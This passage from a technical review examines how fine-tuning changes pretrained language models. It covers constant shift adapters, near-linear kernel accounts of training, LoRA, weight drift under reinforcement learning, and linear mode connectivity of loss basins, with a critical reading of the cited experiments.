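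A constant added at the last layer has no later units to gate, so it just makes some tokens more likely. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single last-layer vector on maths problems with reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training, mostly by making the answer begin with "To". Appending "To" to the base model's prompt produced about three quarters of that gain. The last-layer vector achieved much less in Llama-3.1-8B.

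Some of a constant's effect may therefore come from how an answer opens, with no gating of internal features. Experiments by Gröger and colleagues on six text-generation benchmarks do not rule this out. LoRA kept 83% of its gain when active only while the model processed the prompt, and 12% when active only while it generated the answer. The model selects its first word as it finishes processing the prompt, so the 83% includes any benefit from a better opening.

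In Qwen, a vector added one layer before the last did better than one added at the last layer. Sinii and colleagues found that the earlier-layer vector kept more than half of its gain when they added it after the final attention step, so it worked largely through the last MLP block and the output layer.

### What a constant can memorise

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already holds the expertise and that the constant push puts it to use. But a shift adapter trained on the 26-entry map answered 86% of held-out prompts correctly, and the base model could not have already learned that map because its entries were assigned at random. The 74% in the table above came from splitting a trained LoRA, which had stored some of the map in its input-dependent part.

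A shift adapter can store only a limited number of entries. When trained on 300 entries, it returned about 216, but when trained on 500, it returned only 115. A rank-one LoRA returned 95% of 500 entries.

To separate the skill of using a table from the table's entries, Gröger and colleagues averaged 24 shift adapters trained on different tables. With this average alone, the model invented an entry in 98% of its answers. When they added a second vector trained on another table, the model returned that table's entries 99% of the time. The model seems to reuse a general lookup ability, while the added vector supplies the content.

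A successful constant also does not prove that the network already had the skill. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a wide enough network with frozen random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if training adjusts only its biases. With enough random units, some will be close to the ones the function needs, and sufficiently negative biases can silence the rest. This is pure gating, but the random network had no skill to begin with. The proof requires enormous layers and a separate bias for each unit. A shift adapter usually has fewer numbers per layer than the next layer has units, so it has much less freedom to select a new function this way.

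Generalisation better indicates what pretraining supplied. After training on eight of the 26 keys in the lookup table, a shift adapter answered 28% of prompts with those keys and 0.1% of prompts with the others. On the traits, training on eight examples produced 59% of the gain from 80, measured on unseen prompts. Pretraining must have supplied much of a trait that generalises from so few examples.

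Gröger and colleagues also tried to predict what a shift adapter could learn. They used lists of made-up words and six rules, each with three possible answers, and trained a linear readout on the unadapted model's hidden states. The readout and the shift adapters both learned rules based on the first letter or the number of words, with accuracies from 0.70 to 1.00. Neither learned to count letters or vowels. Across four models, the readout's accuracy and the adapter's had a correlation of 0.98, but this mainly reflects the gap between the easy rules and the impossible ones, which included a "rule" that assigned labels at random and so could not be predicted on new inputs by any method.

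The vowel count is the most interesting failure because a larger update did somewhat better. On Llama-3.2-3B, a rank-64 LoRA scored 0.55, the shift adapter 0.37, and guessing 0.33. The LoRA's input-dependent changes apparently built part of a computation that the shift adapter could not select by adding a constant.

### Early checkpoints and mixed data

How much a constant can do also depends on how far pretraining has progressed. Gröger and colleagues trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. The table gives the number that appeared in most answers, over three runs:

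| Method | After 9 billion tokens | After 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| LoRA's shared part alone | 0 | 37–40 |
| LoRA without its shared part | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7–8 | 38–41 |

At the earlier checkpoint, LoRA needed both parts. Gröger and colleagues infer that the capacity had not yet formed. But each LoRA trained on only 160 answers, so the model may already have learned a good deal about these scripts, but not in a form that one push could select.

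The training data may also make a constant push look more important than it would be in broader fine-tuning. Each adapter in these experiments learned a single task or behaviour, so a push that suited every example was useful. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that models fine-tuned on narrow subjects carried a constant bias towards those subjects even on unrelated web text. Replacing the biased component with the original model's activations made three models worse on the fine-tuning data. In two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, which suggests overfitting.

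Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the bias considerably, and broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. This fits the earlier argument that varied data call for a context-dependent gate. A constant push can produce such a gate if the frozen layers already distinguish the contexts, but otherwise the update itself has to vary with the input.

Cai and colleagues saw this limit when they trained models to imitate teachers that were less like them. When the teacher was similar to the model, constant vectors, LoRA and full training performed about equally. As the difference grew, full training did best, LoRA came second and constant vectors did worst. We would expect this order if the corrections needed depended more and more on the input.

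## Near-linear training around pretrained weights

A constant vector pushes every input the same way. The near-linear account is much less restrictive because it allows every weight to change and the effect to differ between inputs. It assumes only that the weights change little enough for the output to respond almost linearly. Fine-tuning then amounts to fitting a linear model whose input features were fixed by pretraining. These input features are different from the features discussed so far, and a network can train almost linearly while rewriting some of what its units detect.

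### The first-order expansion

Let f(x; θ) be one of the network's outputs, such as the score of a particular token, for input x and weights θ. Close to the pretrained weights θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives the change in output per unit change in each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in x, because computing the gradient involves the whole nonlinear network. It works like a linear regression with one feature per weight, and theorists call these tangent features.

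Suppose gradient descent takes one step on a training example x′. With learning rate η, the weights change by −ηχ∇f(x′; θ₀), where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Substituting this into the expansion shows that the output on any other input x changes by

−ηχ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′), is large when the same weight changes would move the model's outputs on x and x′ in the same direction. If K stays fixed during training, the fine-tuned model's output on x is the pretrained model's output plus a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the training examples xᵢ.

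K also determines how quickly the network learns. With squared error and very small steps, the part of the error along an eigenvector of K shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. A part with an eigenvalue of 1 therefore takes 100 times as long to shrink by the same factor as one with an eigenvalue of 100.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that it stays constant when an infinitely wide network trains from suitably scaled random weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019) that such lazy training does not require infinite width.

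Neither result covers a pretrained network of ordinary size. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) therefore set two conditions for what they call kernel behaviour. The first, linearisation, is that each step changes the output by approximately the gradient times the weight change. The second, fixed features, is that the gradient stays approximately the same throughout training. Both are necessary because thousands of very small steps can each satisfy the first condition but together change the gradient.

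### The tangent features of one unit

For a unit without a bias, f = v · ReLU(w · x), the tangent features on an active input are

- ReLU(w · x), for changing the readout weight v
- v · x, for changing the upstream weights w

The gradients for v and w are both zero when the unit is inactive. Changing v gates the feature. Changing w can gate or rewrite it, because the part of v · x parallel to w changes only the length of w, which gates the feature, while the perpendicular part turns w, which rewrites it.

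Without its bias, the unit from the first section has w = (3, 4) and v = 2, and its output on x = (2, 1) is 20. A second unit with w = (0.3, 0.4) and v = 20 computes the same function. Suppose we update each unit with one gradient step, just large enough to raise this output by 1 under the linear approximation.

| | w = (3, 4), v = 2 | w = (0.3, 0.4), v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the change from v | 83% | 0.05% |
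| Share from lengthening w | 13% | 80% |
| Share from turning w | 3% | 20% |
| Rotation of w | 0.19° | 1.1° |
| Error of the linear approximation | 0.007 | 0.00002 |

Rewriting accounts for six times as much of the second unit's change, yet the linear approximation is more accurate for that unit. The approximation's error comes from v and w changing together, and v hardly changes in the second unit. Near-linear training alone therefore doesn't imply gating.

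Tiny rotations can also add up across units, like the small shifts in the toxicity experiments. Together they could carry information that no pretrained feature carried, even though no single unit detects anything noticeably different.

Conversely, some gating is not near-linear. The tangent features are computed with each ReLU unit fixed as on or off according to its pretrained weights. The first unit, with its original bias of −5, outputs 10 on (2, 1). Lowering the bias by 10 silences it, but the linear approximation predicts an output of −10, because it subtracts 20 without stopping at zero. If fine-tuning silenced many strongly active units, linearisation could fail even though training had only gated features.

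### Why pretraining makes the change small

The next term of the expansion shows when the linear approximation is good. Writing g for the gradient, Δ for the weight change and H for the matrix of second derivatives,

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

As in the random-subspace calculation, the shortest weight change that changes the output by c has length c/‖g‖ to first order. The second-order term is then at most ‖H‖c²/(2‖g‖²), where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in any direction. As a share of the required change, that is

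‖H‖c / (2‖g‖²)

In the infinitely wide networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, ‖H‖ becomes negligible relative to ‖g‖². Chizat and colleagues studied rescaling. Multiplying the network's output by α multiplies both g and H by α, which divides the nonlinear share by α. Pretraining can reduce c, because a model that already leans towards the right answer needs only a small change. Halving c halves the nonlinear share.

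Malladi and colleagues argue that a good prompt has this effect. Their models fill in blanks in text, so a model can classify a film review followed by "It was ___" by choosing between "great" and "terrible". If the model already gives the right word a probability of 0.95, χ has size 0.05. With a new output layer that gives each class a probability of 0.5, χ would start ten times as large, and each gradient step is proportional to χ.

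They prove that both conditions hold as the network becomes infinitely wide, if pretraining solves the prompted task perfectly in that limit. The network must also be stable, meaning that its output does not grow with width, and fine-tuning must still be able to change that output. The theorem does not give the size of the nonlinear part in a real model.

### Fourteen tasks for RoBERTa

Malladi and colleagues were the first to systematically test this idea in language models. They used RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, from film-review sentiment to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they drew five small datasets with 16 or 64 examples per class. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, which computes K at the pretrained weights and fits the training examples without changing any weights.

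The kernel matched fine-tuning closely on some tasks and fell well short on others. With 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, the accuracies included:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| CR (customer reviews) | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

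By their criteria, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on eight of those. Solving a task with the kernel is not enough to establish kernel behaviour, because it shows only that the tangent features can solve the task, and fine-tuning may not use them.

The thresholds were lenient, as the researchers acknowledge. The kernel counted as solving a task if it reached 90% of fine-tuning's score. On RTE, a two-way task, fine-tuning with 16 examples per class reached 60% accuracy, so the kernel needed only 54%, which is barely better than guessing. The test for linearisation required the first-order expansion to recover only half of fine-tuning's improvement. The features counted as fixed if the kernel's entries had changed on average by less than twice their original size, so an entry could fall from 1 to −0.9 and still pass. The results are good evidence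 that the linear part is often large, but much weaker evidence that the kernel stays constant.

Without a prompt, and with a new output layer, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with a prompt. This happened even though the new layer was first fitted to the frozen network so that fine-tuning did not start from random output weights.

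Malladi and colleagues suggest that poor prompts also explain the failures. The TREC prompt, for instance, was little more than a colon. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, some of which do not fit it well. The original model was already much better than chance on SNLI and a similar task, MNLI, but the kernel did poorly on both. On RTE the original model was close to chance, yet the kernel could match fine-tuning. Starting near the right answer therefore seems helpful but neither necessary nor sufficient.

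Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also complicates the theory because it rescales each weight's gradient according to its recent history. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry, and Malladi and colleagues derive a corresponding kernel, ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)). But they cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general later in training. On news classification, the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam failed the linearity test. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the best-performing learning rate, which was large enough to take training out of the near-linear regime.

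### LoRA as a random projection

The kernel view also offers an explanation of LoRA. At the start of training, one of LoRA's two thin matrices is random and the other is zero, so only the zero matrix receives a gradient. That gradient is the full weight matrix's gradient multiplied by the random matrix. LoRA's tangent features are therefore a random projection of the tangent features of full fine-tuning.

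Random projections approximately preserve inner products (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Since K consists of inner products, LoRA with a high enough rank has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning. If both train near-linearly, they should learn almost the same function. Malladi and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning performed similarly on several tasks with plain gradient descent.

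The typical error of such a projection shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the rank. At rank one, the error would be large for any single matrix, but the kernel sums contributions from many matrices, and their errors partly cancel. The argument explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning is near-linear. It also doesn't apply to TinyLoRA, which restricts updates to each matrix's strongest directions.

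The projection argument requires enough random directions to imitate full fine-tuning on the training examples, whereas the intrinsic-dimension account requires only enough to solve the task. A task could therefore have a low intrinsic dimension even if a model restricted to those directions learned quite a different function from a fully fine-tuned one.

### Penalising distance

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary fine-tuning is not necessarily near-linear, but that adding a suitable penalty to the loss can make it so. Their penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², pulls the weights θ back towards their pretrained values θ₀.

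The first step of the proof bounds how far the weights can travel. Let E be the size of the pretrained model's error on the training data, and let L be the largest factor by which a weight change can alter the outputs. With squared error, the loss pushes the weights away from θ₀ at a speed of at most 2LE, provided that the error never rises above its starting value. The penalty pulls them back at a speed of λ times their distance from θ₀, so

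‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

which never exceeds 2LE/λ. Without the penalty, the bound is 2LEt and grows for as long as training continues. The bound also supports the earlier argument about a good start, because it is proportional to E.

If the gradient changes with the weights at a rate of at most L′, then by Taylor's theorem the linear (first-order) expansion at the trained weights is wrong by at most ½L′‖θ − θ₀‖², which is at most 2L′L²E²/λ². Doubling the penalty λ divides this last bound by four.

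Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' main theorem instead bounds the gap between the network and a linear model trained separately without the penalty. This bound keeps growing with training time even when λ is large, which makes sense because a strong penalty holds the network back while the linear model continues to fit the data.

They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA on two tasks, classifying sentiment (SST-2) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). In the table, the distance is how far the weights moved, and the gap is the difference between the network's outputs and the linear model's, at one point in training.

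| λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty reliably reduced the distance but did not always reduce the gap. On SST-2, a weak penalty cut the distance by more than a third, yet the gap grew. The strongest penalty cut the distance almost ninefold but the gap by only 39%. Accuracy barely changed until the penalty became very strong, so the models did not need to move as far as they did. The experiment supports the claim that good solutions lie close to the pretrained weights more than it supports the claim that linearity changes steadily with distance.

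### Steady drift in reinforcement learning

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems with checkable answers. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual weights through 12 such runs, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. For each weight that changed, they fitted a straight line to its value over training and calculated R², the share of its variation that the line explains. They did the same for the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of answers.

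The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 for the weights and between 0.73 and 0.84 for the log-probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning gave 0.43 and 0.34, but that comparison was poorly matched because it used a different model from most of the reinforcement-learning runs and a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times their usual rate.

This is linearity in time, which is different from linearity in the weights. A network could move steadily in one direction until it was far outside the region where the first-order expansion holds. A truly linear model would usually slow down as its error shrank, so it would not change linearly with time. But if the weights and the log-probabilities both drift steadily, the log-probabilities must be roughly linear in the weights along that one path. This is consistent with linearisation, but it does not test whether the kernel stays fixed.

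Wang and colleagues also examined how the change passes through a layer. If a layer computes Wx and both its weights and its input drift over time, its output changes by

(ΔW x₀ + W₀ Δx)t + ΔW Δx t²

where ΔW and Δx are the changes per step. In a representative layer, the squared term was negligible. Most of the change came from W₀Δx, which means that the layer was applying nearly its original weights to inputs that earlier layers had shifted. This resembles the toxicity experiments, in which small shifts from many earlier units altered how strongly later units fired. It doesn't rule out rewriting, since the shifted inputs could carry new information.

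They attribute the steady drift to noise in the reward. When the final answer is correct, every token in the response is rewarded, including the mistakes, and only the most consistent patterns remain after averaging over many steps. They prove that the gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient for successful answers at the start of training. However, the proof assumes lazy training, so it is not evidence that training is lazy.

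An experiment partly supported the noise explanation. When Wang and colleagues randomly reversed the sign of the loss on individual tokens in supervised fine-tuning, the median R² for the weights rose from 0.43 to 0.58, though more noise eventually lowered it again. Noise can therefore make training more linear, but it did not make supervised fine-tuning as linear as reinforcement learning.

### Testing the expansion directly

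Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. Using publicly released models, they inserted the actual weight change into the first-order expansion and used KL divergence to compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the fine-tuned model's.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 |
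| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.052 |

A divergence of 0.06 in natural-logarithm units means that the fine-tuned model gives the tokens it tends to choose about 6% more probability, on a geometric average, than the linear approximation does. At 12.73 the ratio is over 300,000, so the first-order expansion is useless for these two supervised models.

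The small values for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret because an unchanged model would match its linear approximation perfectly. Part of the difference between methods may therefore reflect how much each one changed the model. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the divergence between each fine-tuned model and its starting point.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the angle between the main directions in which each layer's activations varied before and after training. This angle was consistently small for reinforcement learning and substantially larger for supervised fine-tuning. They calculated the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 examples. Its entries changed little under reinforcement learning, but the changes under supervised fine-tuning were larger and much more varied. Together with the divergences, these results are the best evidence that reinforcement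 learning can meet both of Malladi and colleagues' conditions in a modern language model.

Near-linear training has a cost when the required answer does not suit the kernel. For a list of target labels y, Nguyen and colleagues measure the fit by

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the kernel's squared entries. The value is high when y lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which near-linear training learns quickly. In a small experiment, they pretrained networks on handwritten digits with some digits much rarer than others, and then used reinforcement learning to improve the rare ones. The more uneven the pretraining data, the worse the kernel fitted the rare digits and the longer the networks took to learn them.

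### Singular directions

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared each weight matrix's strongest singular directions and its singular values before and after training. Reinforcement learning rotated the directions only slightly and left the singular values almost identical, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed both much more.

One of their comparisons used two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with similar mathematical performance, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. The difference remained, so it wasn't simply due to the supervised model having learned more mathematics. Models trained with DPO, or with reinforcement learning as tool-using agents, also kept their main directions. The DPO result fits the earlier finding that DPO suppressed toxic text while hardly changing the units that produced it.

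A more striking statistic is less reliable. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights exactly unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. Rounding therefore hides any change to such a weight of less than about 0.004. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. (Nguyen and colleagues list 69.5% unchanged weights for the supervised Klear model, but Zhu and colleagues give 0.6% for that model and 69.5% for the reinforcement learning that followed, so the higher figure is probably a mix-up.)

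Zhu and colleagues attribute the stable directions partly to the way reinforcement learning keeps each step close to the current model, either through an explicit KL penalty or by limiting how much one update can change a token's probability. If a step changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most K̂, and the curvature is at least μ in every direction the weights move, the weight change has length at most about √(2K̂/μ).

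Second, a small update to a weight matrix cannot rotate well-separated singular directions far. Wedin's theorem bounds the sine of the rotation angle by the size of the update divided by the gap between those directions' singular values and the rest. With a gap of 4 and an update of size 0.2, the sine is at most 0.05, so the angle is under 3 degrees. If the singular values are close together, the same update could rotate the directions much further.

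They also argue that updates avoid moving along the strongest directions because doing so would change the model's behaviour sharply. They tested this by training only selected weights. Progress was slow when they trained only the weights that contribute most to the strongest directions. When they instead trained the remaining weights, plus those of small magnitude, the run closely followed ordinary training while updating roughly 70% of the parameters.

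Stable singular directions are only indirect evidence of stable features. Turkoglu and colleagues found that random updates disturb these directions less than fine-tuning updates of the same size, so an update can leave them intact and still do harm. A feature can also depend on weaker directions, and Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes most of its changes there.

### Why supervised fine-tuning moves features more

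In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient is the average of ∇log P(y) over the answers in the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the average is over the model's own answers, each weighted by its advantage A(y), which is its reward relative to the average:

average over the model's answers of A(y) ∇log P(y)

Because probabilities sum to 1, the average of ∇log P(y) over the model's own answers is zero. If every answer earns the same reward, the average training update is therefore also zero.

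For the same reason, wording that does not affect the reward receives no gradient on average. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, has to fit the dataset's vocabulary, formatting and style of reasoning, each of which may require further changes to the features.

In the expansion, supervised fine-tuning often starts with a larger c. The resulting large weight changes increase the second-order terms and alter the gradient for later steps. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already produces, and the limits on each update keep the model from changing much in one step.

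Supervised fine-tuning can also be near-linear, as it was in Malladi and colleagues' examples, which used small datasets and prompts that suited the model. The networks that Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned on natural images kept their main singular directions almost unchanged. By contrast, the supervised models in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison had learned to write long chains of reasoning. How much the training data differ from the model's existing behaviour probably matters more than whether the fine-tuning is supervised.

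Training conditions may also explain some of the difference, since the public models differ in their data, learning rates and number of steps. Zhu and colleagues' comparison on the 14-billion-weight model controls for mathematical performance but not for all of these. A cleaner experiment would use supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model wrote itself, with the same learning rate and number of steps as the reinforcement-learning run. If features still moved more than under reinforcement learning, something other than unfamiliar text would have to be the cause.

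### What happens in longer runs

The theoretical guarantees weaken as training continues. Malladi and colleagues' kernel for Adam covers only the early stage of training, and without a penalty, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' limit on distance grows with time. Zhu and colleagues' bounds apply to one step. Over 3,000 steps of 0.01 degrees each, a singular direction could rotate by 30 degrees if every step turned it the same way, but only by about half a degree if the steps pointed in random directions. The steady drift that Wang and colleagues observed suggests that successive updates tend to reinforce one another, so small steps alone do not guarantee a small total change.

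The longest run in Zhu and colleagues' comparison lasted over 3,000 steps and covered mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The main singular directions still rotated only slightly, although fewer stored weights remained unchanged than in most of the other runs. Long training can therefore preserve these directions, at least in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The run may still have left the near-linear regime, because the gradients can change while the strongest directions of each matrix barely move.

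Nguyen and colleagues found that linearity began to fail when they extended training on difficult mathematics problems from 512 to 2,048 steps. The model increasingly forgot how to solve easier problems but, when allowed 128 tries at each, solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. They interpret this as the model gradually leaving the lazy regime and adapting its representations. The timing is consistent with that interpretation, but the problem scores alone do not show whether training built new features or combined old ones in new ways.

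Difficult problems also provide little training signal at first. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples 16 answers, all 16 will be wrong about 85% of the time. Every answer then gets the same reward, so the problem contributes no gradient. Some of the apparent preference for old features may therefore come from which problems produce a usable reward rather than from the geometry of the pretrained weights.

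Wang and colleagues tested how far the early direction remains useful by extrapolating the change over the first 300 steps without further training. Performance on a mathematics competition peaked when they extrapolated to about step 900 and then declined. They attribute the decline to errors in estimating the direction, which grow with the length of the extrapolation. In actual training, the weights stopped following straight lines when the model's answers became nearly deterministic, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the near-determinism caused the loss of linearity or resulted from it.

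## Loss basins around pretrained weights

The near-linear account stops applying once fine-tuning has moved the weights far enough to change the tangent features. Even then, the new weights may lie in the same low-loss region as the old ones. According to the loss-basin account, pretraining ends in a wide low-loss region, and fine-tuning usually finds a solution within it. If so, the features that the low loss depends on should survive.

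### Measuring a barrier

To check whether two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B share a basin, researchers usually test the networks on the straight line between them:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ between 0 and 1

*BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier, which comes from Frankle and colleagues:

barrier = max over λ of L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

L is the loss, and the two networks at the ends of the line should have similar losses. If the barrier between them is close to zero, they have linear mode connectivity. The test uses a straight line because curved paths of low loss connect almost any two trained networks.

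Two networks can have the same features and still be separated by a loss barrier. Suppose both compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the first has input weights (1, −1) and the second has (−1, 1). They contain the same two units in a different order. Halfway between them, both input weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. If the data are x = 1 and x = −1, each with target 1, the squared error is 0 for both networks and 1 at the midpoint.

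Separately trained networks generally end up with their units in different orders, so researchers often reorder one network's units to match the other's before interpolating. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the loss barrier between some networks this way, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tests more general kinds of matching on independently trained vision and language models. Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint largely avoid the problem because their units start in the same order.

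Near-linear training is enough to prevent a barrier. If the outputs are linear in the weights, the network at θ(λ) outputs a weighted average of the two end networks' outputs. For a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, its loss is at most the same weighted average of their losses. A barrier between two fine-tuned networks is therefore a sign that the linear approximation broke down somewhere between them. The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence that the approximation held, since a very nonlinear network can also have low loss all along the line.

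### Fine-tuning twice from one checkpoint

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned them on other photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They found essentially no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on the same data, but clear barriers between two networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights.

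The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together in weight space. On photographs, two fine-tuned networks were 193 apart, while two trained from scratch were 815 apart. Each fine-tuned network was about 165 from the pretrained weights, which implies that the two runs moved in directions roughly 72 degrees apart. Even so, networks between the two fine-tuned networks in weight space worked as well as those two, and some worked slightly better.

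Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a convex set of weights, with a loss that varies little on average inside the set and rises outside it. For photographs, the error rate in the basin averaged 21.1% and typically varied by less than 0.4 percentage points.

Later papers sometimes cite this finding as a theorem. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) states as "Theorem 1" that fine-tuned models stay in the basin of their checkpoint, whatever their tasks or training settings, and derives linear mode connectivity as a corollary. Neyshabur and colleagues observed a pattern in image classifiers but did not prove a theorem. No such theorem could cover all training settings, because a large enough learning rate will take the weights out of any bounded region. The corollary also assumes that the basin is approximately convex, which is most of what needs to be proved. *Towards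 Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) had already warned that weights may leave the flat region when the new data differ a lot from the pretraining data.

The original results also show how much a network can change without meeting a barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two layers represent the similarities between inputs in the same way. After fine-tuning on X-rays, the CKA with the pretrained network was 0.62 in the first layer but only 0.05 in the last block. In every layer, two fine-tuned networks resembled each other more than either resembled the pretrained one, and their CKA with each other was 0.82 in the first block and 0.16 in the last. The main barrier test uses performance on the new task, so it shows that the fine-tuned networks found compatible solutions but is only indirect evidence of whether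 the pretrained features survived.

Neyshabur and colleagues attribute some of the benefit of pretraining to low-level statistics of the data, such as the distribution of pixel values, rather than to reused visual features. When they shuffled the pixels of the new images, which makes learned shapes useless, pretrained networks still trained much faster than randomly initialized ones.

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that averaging the weights of two networks fine-tuned on different tasks gives activations in each layer close to the average of the two networks' activations. This held even where linear mode connectivity failed, as it often does across tasks because each network is good at only one of them. Zhou and colleagues link the effect to a flat loss landscape and a short distance between the two sets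 of weights. The result does not distinguish gating from rewriting, because for a unit that stays active, w · x is linear in w whether fine-tuning lengthens w or turns it.

### When one task has several basins

Fine-tuning a language model from a single checkpoint can lead to more than one basin. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied many copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their training differed only in the order of the data and the random initial weights of the new output layer. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but some pairs had large barriers between them.

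The copies fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between them. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, so they tended to accept "the dog was scared by the cat" as following from "the dog scared the cat". Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to syntax but relied on other shortcuts. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters on two other tasks, recognising duplicate questions and judging grammar.

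The measure used to find the clusters was the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line. It is stricter than the ordinary barrier, which compares only the two end points. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on the line are 1.0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. None of them is above the straight line between the two end losses, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But the middle loss of 0.6 is 0.35 above the average of its neighbors, 0.3 and 0.2, so the convexity gap is at least 0.35.

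More training did not merge the clusters. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those well inside either cluster became more separated from the other. The choice between word overlap and syntax may therefore depend on chance early in fine-tuning. This would make sense if pretraining had supplied features for both strategies and each run had amplified a different set, but Juneja and colleagues did not examine the features. They also measured barriers in the new task's loss, so both clusters could lie inside one basin of the pretraining loss.

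In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) explicitly link barriers to internal mechanisms. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both losses unaffected. For instance, a network that classifies objects by shape should be unaffected by a change of background. They conjecture that if a barrier remains after accounting for symmetries such as the order of the units, the two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They show this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

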